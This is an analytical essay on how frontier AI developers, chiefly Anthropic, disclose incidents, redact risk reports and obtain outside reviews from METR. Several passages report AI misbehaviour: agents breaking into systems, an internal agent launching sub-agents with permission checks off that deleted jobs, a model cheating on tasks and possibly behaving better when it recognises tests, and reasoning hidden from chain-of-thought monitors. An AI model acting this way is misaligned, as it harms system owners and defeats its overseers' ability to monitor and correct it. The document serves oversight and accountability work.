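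Before that case became public, the office of US Representative Casar had sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about questions the company had not fully answered. These included which period, models and types of evaluation the search covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A developer should answer both questions in its first disclosure, even if the answer to the second is "we don't know yet".

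After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is a useful but small check on the method. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 percent of the time. The search's designers also knew what the four looked like, so it may do worse on other kinds of incidents. Still, any developer that corrects a count should do as Anthropic did and explain why the first search failed, give the size of the second, and report whether the second would have caught the known cases.

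### The April update on Claude Mythos Preview

In its off-cycle update of 7 April 2026 on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a known risk had grown, rating it "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison with previous models is valuable because a scale with only a few steps does not show small increases.

The February and April ratings are not quite comparable because the February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations and the April update excluded them. If the narrower definition had any effect, it should have lowered the rating, so the real increase may have been somewhat larger than the wording suggests.

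Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model, yet still judged the risk to be higher. The model was much more capable than its predecessors, staff let it work more independently, and it was better at getting around restrictions. The jump in ability also led Anthropic to give less weight to the good record of earlier models and to experiments in which it had deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, because those experiments used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

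The update also discloses errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but it wrote that they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". For example, before training a model, Anthropic checks the simulated training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating. This check found numerous problems but missed others, and Anthropic trained the model on some of the faulty tasks. The company had not measured how effective the check was.

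A developer that admits errors should also set a deadline for fixing them. If Anthropic's April update had given a date or model by which the company had to fix each error, readers could have checked whether it had done so when it released a more capable model, Mythos 5, in June.

Three days after publication, Anthropic amended the update and added a dated changelog at the front. One change affects the main findings. Anthropic originally wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the amended version, it claims only "an achievable path to significant improvement" for "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified" in Mythos Preview.

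The changelog describes this change as clarifying which risks the passage covers. That is accurate, but the change also lowers the goal from keeping risks low to significant improvement. A reader could learn this only by comparing the two versions, which both have 7 April on the cover. The changelog could have shown the difference in two lines by quoting the old and new sentences.

In another entry, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of its system for monitoring training. This correction matters more than the missing page numbers Anthropic added at the same time, because the untested parts of the system could fail. The overall rating is the same in both versions. Anthropic presumably thought the narrower test still supported the rating, but it should have said so in the changelog.

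### Errata in system cards

On 11 June, Anthropic added a changelog to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had published two days earlier. Most of the entries are small. The company credited an outside contributor to a virology test, changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures and switched to American spelling. It also changed "max effort" to "high effort" as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, correcting an error.

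One line is enough for an erratum this small if it gives both the old and the new text, as the entry on the effort setting does. Another entry mentions only "a minor error" in the description of one figure, so readers have to trust Anthropic that it was minor.

The same list includes a change to the product. Anthropic had altered the safeguard that limits Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, and requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model. The original description was accurate on the day of release, so this is not a correction. Changes to safeguards should appear under a separate heading with the date they took effect, so that readers don't have to search for them among spelling corrections. Anthropic kept some information about the first version of the safeguard in its discussion of model welfare.

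An error in a risk rating matters even if only one word is wrong. In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". But the April rating had been "very low, but higher than for previous models", and when the company raised its rating in August, it gave "very low" as the previous level. Readers of the June summary would have thought that the rise had already happened. Anthropic corrected a risk rating in the summary on 25 June, probably this one. The card had then been out for 16 days, long enough for journalists and officials to quote it. A correction like this should come first in the changelog and explain whether the judgement or only the wording was wrong.

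A developer may also have to reinterpret results that were correct. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from Anthropic's November 2026 system card. Anthropic had earlier reported a one-time jump in its models' capability scores, but it now finds that the scores are "better modeled by a change of slope". After a one-time jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. A steeper slope means that the pace itself has increased, which Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect. The threshold is a doubling of the pace, and Anthropic estimates that progress is now 1.88 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

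Interpreting the data as a jump was probably reasonable at the time, so the earlier documents need only a note listing the conclusions that relied on that interpretation, not a restatement. In April, for instance, Anthropic attributed the unusual gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research.

The November card presents its misalignment analysis as changes to the eight claims in the August report. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities, which weakened the first claim and parts of two others. It treated the remaining five as unchanged and kept the rating at "low" because it believed its conclusions would hold even without some of the evidence.

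Mowshowitz likes the format but fears it will let Anthropic keep using arguments that are no longer credible by dismissing each small change. Three successive cards could indeed each report a claim as "slightly weaker" without anyone checking how much support it still had. A developer can guard against this by also describing how far each claim has weakened since it was first made.

### From event to disclosure

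The dates for the attack on Hugging Face in this table come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage of it.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Where the developer described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological classifiers off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Probably by April 2026, when the gap closed | 14 August 2026 | Risk report |
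| Contractors' misuse of an API key | Several weeks in spring 2026 | April 2026, from an outside tip | 14 August 2026 | Risk report |
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Separate assessment of the incidents |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, from Hugging Face | Incident report, 26 August 2026 |

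Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, so in that case the victim's monitoring worked faster than the developer's. When nobody reports a break-in, the developer can take months to find it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the one in January.

Late discovery and late disclosure need different remedies. The classifier gap lasted about eleven months before Anthropic closed it, and the company disclosed it publicly about four months later. Better testing of the filters could have shortened the gap, but the delay in disclosure depended on Anthropic's publication schedule, because its rules for off-cycle updates don't cover failed safeguards.

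There are two good reasons to delay disclosure: reviewing 133 million exchanges takes time, and describing an open gap helps attackers find it. The second reason mostly stopped applying in April, when the classifiers began to run. In June, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 system card, which discusses how its biological findings affect the analysis in the most recent risk report. That was still the February report, which contained the rating Anthropic corrected in August.

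Quick disclosure also has a drawback, as the incomplete search in July showed. It was still the better choice, because other developers could start checking their own evaluations at once, and Anthropic corrected the count less than six weeks later. The UK's AI Security Institute was also quick to report an incident from its testing in late July, disclosing it on 4 August.

A reasonable rule would be to publish a short notice within 30 days of closing a gap, the same time Anthropic allows itself for updates on internal models. The developer can state in the notice which records it has and hasn't searched so far, and publish the full review later.

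An incident report such as OpenAI's can explain in detail what the agents did, but it doesn't replace a new assessment of the overall risk. The developer's next risk report or system card should therefore list every incident since the previous report and state whether each one changed a risk rating.

### An entry for a newly found risk

The example entry below covers the classifier gap. A developer can use the same fields for a new threat or a risk that has grown, and write "none" where a field doesn't apply.

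| Field | Entry for the classifier gap |
|---|---|
| What was found | The classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractor feedback platforms. One internal flag had switched off both blocking and logging |
| Type of event | Failed safeguard, and an error in the February 2026 report, which had not considered these platforms |
| Since when | May 2025 to April 2026 |
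| How and when the developer found it | Probably by April 2026. The developer should give the exact date and state whether a test, a tip or an audit revealed the gap |
| Models affected | All models with these classifiers that contractors could use during the period, listed by name |
| Exposure | Roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Many vendors' screening would not have stopped a malicious applicant |
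| Evidence of harm | Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 92 and found no clearly concerning misuse |
| Effect on past ratings | February 2026, known chemical and biological weapons: "low" instead of "very low" |
| Effect on the present rating | No higher than "low" in August, so no rise from the corrected February rating |
| Remedy | Classifiers running on this traffic since April 2026 |
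| Remaining doubt | Harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 may have missed, 348 unread red-teaming transcripts, and similar gaps elsewhere |

Developers should report the doubts that remain so that readers can follow them up, though they will be tempted to leave out doubts that invite questions they can't yet answer. Each doubt should stay in later reports until the developer has resolved it or explained why it no longer matters. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. By then the company will have had about ten months since closing this gap to look for others. It should report where it looked as well as what it found.

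## Deciding what to withhold from the public version

A detailed description of a weak safeguard can help somebody get past it. Developers therefore remove some passages from a risk report before they publish it, and share the full text with a smaller group. Readers of the public version cannot check the missing parts, so a developer should remove as little as it can and describe what it removed.

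### What each ground costs the reader

The usual grounds for withholding are public safety, security, trade secrets, legal duties and privacy. Anthropic's policy lists all of these except security, which can fall under the others, and states that the list is not complete.

Public safety is the strongest reason for withholding details, and readers usually lose little by it, because they need to know how large a weakness is but not how to exploit it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring misses some use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to switch it off. According to ai.rud.is, the company described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on the description might learn how to avoid the monitor. Readers of the public version still know that the monitoring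 has gaps, and they have the sampling rates, so they can judge how much less weight to give it.

Anthropic's redactions on security were less helpful. It lists ten controls that protect its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access and hardware security keys. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the caveats affect minor controls or the most important ones. Anthropic could have stated whether any of the caveats would let a criminal group steal the weights, since the controls are meant to stop such groups, among others.

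Trade secrecy is the most troublesome reason for withholding information, because the information may be the main evidence for a rating, and the company benefits commercially from withholding it whether the risk is high or low. In August, for example, Anthropic reported that its AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, its threshold for automated research, but METR got 1.97 from the unredacted figures. Competitors would no doubt like to see such figures, but a reader told only "less than two" couldn't tell that the company was within 2 percent of its threshold.

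In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) promised to withhold commercial information only where no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it. It applied the same condition to its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Under its current policy, Anthropic can make redactions to protect intellectual property without meeting this condition, although it promises to minimize redactions and asks outside reviewers whether the balance is reasonable. Developers should keep the condition, because almost anything about a frontier model is commercially sensitive to some degree.

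Legal duties can prevent a developer from publishing evidence that readers need to judge a risk rating. For example, a government laboratory might test a model with classified questions about nerve agents, and the law might forbid the developer to publish the score. If the risk rating depends on that score, nobody without clearance can judge the rating. The developer may still be able to disclose whether the rating would be the same without the test. Anthropic also counts contracts with third parties as legal duties. A contract is a weaker reason to withhold information, because a developer can negotiate the right to publish a general description before it signs.

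Withholding private details hardly ever affects the conclusion. In August, Anthropic described how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring didn't cover these agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem only from the deletion. Readers can understand the incident without knowing the employee's name.

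That account is also a good example of how to describe an incident without dangerous detail, because it gives the cause, the missing control and the remaining gap. Anthropic redacted another incident in the same report entirely, although The Next Web reports that the Claude model reviewing the draft judged that Anthropic could have published a more general version.

### Who reads which version

The table shows who receives what under Anthropic's policy, the EU Code and California's law. The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services each receive documents separate from Anthropic's risk report.

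| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The public version, which discloses every redaction, usually with a brief reason |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted version |
| At least 200 employees | The complete report |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and the internal feedback on it |
| Outside reviewers, when the company uses them | Everything except what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights |
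| EU AI Office | The Model Report, complete unless national security law requires redactions |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |

Anthropic's outside reviewers can see more than most of its staff. The company says it won't withhold material from them merely because it is sensitive or might leak, though it may give different sections to different reviewers. Even before the current policy, METR (2026) received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

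Until July 2026, Anthropic gave the complete report to all regular-clearance staff. It ended this practice because it considered some material too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, since every additional reader could leak the material. But the change weakens an internal check, because Anthropic relies on employees with the complete text to object if the public version conceals too much, and fewer employees may now be able to do so.

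The policy also doesn't specify how the company chooses the 200. If most of them had worked on the report, they might be slow to criticize it, so a developer should include people from teams that didn't help write it. The minimum is the same for companies of any size, so it amounts to 10 percent of a staff of 2,000 but only 4 percent of a staff of 5,000.

### When a report is "significantly redacted"

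Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if the redactions omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for evaluating overall risk. The omission must be serious enough that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes this judgement.

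If Anthropic concludes that a model covered by such a report has crossed the company's automated-research threshold, it must arrange a full outside review. In August the company judged that it was just below that threshold, but according to Zinner, it declared the threshold met in a prospectus amendment that November. The rule could therefore matter for its next risk report. It gives the company a reason to redact less, but also to decide that its redactions are not significant.

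Because the test concerns the overall level of risk, a report could pass even if readers couldn't judge one of its four threats. A developer should therefore apply the test to each threat separately. It could also ask a few qualified people who haven't seen the complete report to rate each threat from the public version, then again after reading the complete one. If their ratings change much, the redactions are significant.

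### What the law allows

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under the act, but only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. According to the text at Counsel Stack, a developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for redacting permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

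This list is narrower than Anthropic's. It doesn't mention contracts with third parties, and it includes privacy only where another law protects it. A developer that uses one document to satisfy both its own policy and the act should follow the narrower list.

The section doesn't require the developer to send the removed text to anyone, but because of the five-year rule, the text should still exist if the Attorney General later suspects that a redaction concealed a misleading statement. The rule covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed. A developer only has to summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report, so it can leave out an awkward result and have no redaction to explain, provided the omission doesn't make the summary materially misleading.

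Developers may be franker about unreleased models in their summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, because those summaries are exempt from public records requests. But the section on reporting doesn't stop a developer from also publishing a redacted copy, which would let readers follow the rating from one quarter to the next.

The EU gives its regulator much fuller access. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory can't withhold trade secrets from the Model Report it gives the AI Office, which must handle the report under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The signatory may redact only what the national security laws that apply to it require. For an American company, these presumably include American laws, so the US government could in effect keep some findings from the European regulator.

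The public gets at most a summary, from which the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. The publication measure doesn't require the signatory to mark what it removed. It is unclear whether any signatory has published such a summary. The Code prescribes no title or format, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so a company could argue that its system card already serves as one. A signatory that relies on its system card in this way should say so in the card.

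### One passage, redacted in two ways

Suppose the invented developer has run a laboratory trial of model B with 60 novices, and the details would show attackers where the model is most useful. A blank redaction would look like this:

> We tested whether model B helps novices produce a known biological agent. [Redacted.] We rate the risk "low".

The developer could instead write:

> We tested whether model B helps novices produce a known biological agent. [Redacted for public safety: 300 words on a laboratory trial with 60 novices, including the step they attempted.] Without the withheld results, we would have rated the risk "very low" instead of "low". Our outside reviewers have read them.

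Both versions conceal the step and the results, but readers of the second learn what kind of evidence is missing, which way it points and how much the conclusion depends on it. They still can't check the trial, though they can ask the reviewers whether it was sound. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which doesn't even show which threat the appendix concerns.

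Stating the direction of the evidence tells attackers, in this case, that the model gave novices some help, though they could usually have guessed this from the rating. A developer that gave the direction only when it was reassuring would gain little, because readers would soon learn to treat silence as bad news. Developers should use the same form for every redaction and, where they can't reveal the direction, explain why.

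### Passages that were public last time

Redactions can also hide changes between a developer's successive reports. Suppose a developer writes in March that its monitor checks 25 percent of the actions its coding agents take, then redacts the percentage in September. Coverage may have fallen to 5 percent or risen to 80, or the company may have become more cautious about publishing such figures. The September report discloses the redaction, as Anthropic's policy requires, but readers can't tell which of these happened.

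Anthropic would also have to describe any noteworthy change in its safeguards, so a fall to 5 percent should appear somewhere in the report. But the company decides what is noteworthy, and this duty doesn't cover capability scores. The "significantly redacted" test doesn't solve the problem either, because readers may be able to judge each report on its own but not compare the two.

According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred in the internal traffic that Anthropic samples at a rate of 0.2 percent. If Anthropic redacted that rate in its next report, readers could not tell whether it had started sampling more of this traffic.

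Redacting a figure that was public in the last report protects only the change since then, because the old value is still available. The developer should therefore justify withholding the change itself. It can prepare for this by keeping a list of redactions that covers both reports, as in this invented example:

| Subject | March report | September report | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
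| Share of coding actions monitored | Public, 25% | Redacted for security | Lower than in March. We will publish the figure once we have restored coverage |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Not yet run | Redacted for public safety | Points towards higher risk and raised our rating |
| A way to switch off a monitor | Redacted for security | Public | We fixed this in June. The weakness already existed in March |
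| Classified government test | Redacted by law | Absent | The laboratory did not repeat the test. The March result did not affect our rating |

The third row shows why developers should also explain passages they publish for the first time. Without the explanation, readers might think the weakness was new. Developers can lift many security redactions in this way once they have fixed the problem. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Some now have patches, so Anthropic could probably describe those with little risk.

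The fourth row covers a passage removed without a redaction mark, which is the hardest kind of withholding to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, took the August report as moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Some evidence also never appears in a report at all. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on nonpublic material. A developer should do the same in its own report, even when it has redacted nothing.

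## Having the report reviewed from outside

Readers who can't see the withheld parts of a risk report have to rely on people who can. Those people may test the model, review the report's reasoning, or audit whether the developer followed its own procedures. The table applies each check to the invented developer with the virology questions.

| Check | What the outsider does | What the outsider can miss |
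|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Runs the autumn model on a separate set of virology questions | A weak argument built on sound test results |
| Reviewing the reasoning | Asks whether a score of 75 percent and the filters in place justify the rating "low" | Facts that the developer doesn't know or hasn't shared |
| Auditing procedure | Checks that the report came out on time with the required approvals | A wrong conclusion reached by the right steps |

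While testing a model, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 act against real targets, which nobody could have learned by reading a report. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mainly concern the reasoning, though METR also drew on its own tests. Anthropic calls such reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them.

### The pilot review of October 2025

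METR started its first review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the complete report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

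METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR knew of every special tool or setting needed to get the model's best performance. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is a very small test of it.

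The list still exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring it. Bowman and colleagues add that the work with METR and the internal reviewers supported changes to training that should make the reasoning of later models more faithful and easier to monitor.

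METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. It mainly disputed the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual" and never appear in the chain of thought, so Anthropic's tests and monitors could miss it. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, largely because the model's abilities were so limited.

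An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic then addressed many of them, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. Readers can see that the report improved, but not what most of the dropped objections were.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed the next sabotage report faster, starting on 11 February 2026 and publishing on 12 March. It again saw the complete report and a draft of the internal review, and could ask Anthropic questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supports all five redactions, although METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

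METR again agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating. But METR (2026) added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

METR objected mainly to the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic had found no dangerous, coherent goals. METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. This doubt is serious because Anthropic's finding depends on that claim.

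METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do and relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR wanted predictions that a test could refute, such as which kinds of long tasks the model would fail.

Anthropic's pilot report had assumed that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The new report omitted this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it because the argument about sabotage at other developers depends on it. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about that result but made METR expect more unnoticed errors elsewhere.

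Anthropic revised the report on 3 March after reading METR's draft review. METR (2026) reviewed the revised text separately and dropped two significant and six minor issues. It published both reviews and recommended its review of the original text. With both reviews, readers can see what was wrong at first and what the revision fixed, which they couldn't do with the pilot.

### The May 2026 review of the section on automated research

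METR next reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote in its summary, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The conclusion was that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Anthropic's argument had roughly three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was not close to fully automating AI research.
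2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
3. The risk from automated research was therefore low for the time being.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. At first, three employees thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

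METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on the full list of survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress. METR raised five objections to the survey and called two of them significant.

The first significant problem was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1 percent. Even a hundred such answers could not show that the probability was very low. METR proposed adding an option below 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

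METR also doubted that employees could judge the question accurately. Its randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their work. It was especially sceptical when respondents who had spent little time with the model estimated how much it could improve with better tools.

METR classed the sample size, the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample of staff and all had clearly answered no, as many as 21 percent of staff might have answered yes. Employees read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous capability level in or out. The table with the main question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", wording that could lead people to give low estimates.

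The follow-ups could have biased the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Questioning some of the other 11 people as well would have been fairer, since they might also have misunderstood the threshold.

METR also objected that Anthropic had given no explicit argument for treating AI research as a good early proxy for other fields, though METR thought it probably was one. Anthropic could, for instance, have compared models' performance with that of human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the question because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

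The more important objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 choosing the direction and 90 writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI does those 90 days of work in 9, the project takes 19 days, about a fifth as long, even though people still choose the direction. Overall AI progress would speed up by less if computing power were scarce, but it could still speed up enough to be dangerous. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.

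Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

METR's agreement therefore does little to show that Anthropic's original decision was right. Months of public use can reassure people about an old model, but a developer has no such evidence on the day it releases a new one. Public use also provides little evidence about models used only inside the company, where AI is most likely to speed up AI research first.

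### The two versions and what happened to the objections

The May review also has two versions. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version takes into account two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR again recommends the original.

The more important correction was to the count of answers. One of the five employees who had first given a worrying answer never directly answered the question in the follow-up, but Anthropic counted that person as thinking the model fell short. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing. Anthropic had also left the word "modest" out of its description of the scaffold improvements, which slightly overstated what the survey had ruled out.

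These corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey accurate but wouldn't improve the survey itself, so METR's verdict is the same in both versions of its review. The updated review describes changes that METR expected, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic published them.

Later documents dealt with some of METR's points. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March, before the system card for Claude Mythos Preview came out, but the timing doesn't prove that METR caused the changes.

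| METR's point | What Anthropic did later |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered the survey | Surveyed 18 for Mythos Preview in April |
| Anthropic followed up only on worrying answers | Skipped the follow-up in April and published the first answers |
| Ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration | Estimated in August that progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of two |
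| Monitoring covered only 10 percent of internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Was checking 25 percent of potentially consequential actions through common coding tools by August, which may not be the same measure |

The third change matters most because an estimate of acceleration addresses the danger directly. The increase from 16 to 18 people makes almost no difference.

A developer's next report should include a table that lists every significant objection from reviewers, says whether the developer accepted, rejected or has yet to resolve it, and explains each rejection. Outsiders currently have to piece this together from several documents. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the report team did not endorse every concern the reviewers raised. That is reasonable, but readers need to know which concerns the team did not endorse.

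### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out who may review a risk report. A reviewer must have significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI abilities and know how such evaluations can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

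The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. The word "entirely" weakens this warning, because a firm that earned 80 percent of its income from AI developers could still qualify despite having a strong reason to be lenient. The developer should publish the share of the reviewer's income that comes from the AI industry.

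Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must answer four questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are the reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

The reviewer also judges whether the redactions are justified and whether they matter to any of the disagreements.

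Thirty days is a tight limit. METR took 29 days to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report but ten weeks to review the pilot. For the single chapter on automated research, it took more than seven weeks from the start of the review to produce the versions it sent Anthropic. A reviewer short of time will probably ask fewer questions, and a follow-up question led Anthropic to correct its account of the chain of thought.

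Another problem is that the reviewer's comments can arrive after the company has made its decisions, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. That would help only if the executives also waited for the review before approving the report.

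The rules on publication have improved. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication, although METR could tell the public that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR rephrased one minor issue in the first review to reveal less about the model's training and changed nothing in the second. Under version 3.4, a reviewer must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish what it wants, including any concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

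Anthropic has declared its threshold for automated research met, but the rule requiring outside review of significantly redacted reports may still not apply to its next report. The rule applies only if a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration on its overall pace and on future models. The company could therefore argue that no model in the report has crossed it. Anthropic should commit to a review now, before anyone has to decide whether the rule applies.

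The trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) dates this power to version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April. The Next Web and thezvi both point out that the trust did not use it for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that in the trust's place he would at least request a review next time.

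METR nevertheless reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, so the public got outside scrutiny of two of the four threats even though the trust hadn't requested it. A standing request for every report would be better, because the trust could then get reviews without signaling distrust each time.

### Audits required by law and checks promised by companies

Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer does not judge "substantive outcomes", so the review may reveal little about risk. For example, Anthropic could have published the chapter on automated research on time and with every required approval, and METR would still have found the chapter's evidence inadequate.

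Illinois's SB 315 will require annual outside audits from 2028. Its other duties closely resemble California's, so auditors will probably focus on whether developers follow their own frameworks. That is valuable, particularly if auditors also test whether safeguards work as described. Such tests might have exposed the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

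In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that also provides for outside auditors, alongside internal controls. The accord is voluntary and cannot be legally enforced. Audits of internal controls, too, normally concern procedure.

Embedded evaluators could do more. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. These evaluators could test models, question staff and look for evidence that the company hadn't thought to include in its report. They could also assess the risk themselves instead of only responding to the company's assessment. METR has already tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

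The value of embedded evaluators to the public will depend on what they may publish. The Office of Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic would publish the full findings of METR's review of the company's cybersecurity incidents, and by what date. A developer that invites evaluators in should answer both questions in the contract and publish those terms before the work begins.

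## Comparing the reports of different developers

Comparing two developers' reports involves all the problems of comparing one developer's successive reports, and the developers also cover different risks, run different tests and set different thresholds. They also use the term "system card" differently. Meta has a library of 22 system cards that, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, mainly explain how AI systems rank and recommend content on Facebook and Instagram.

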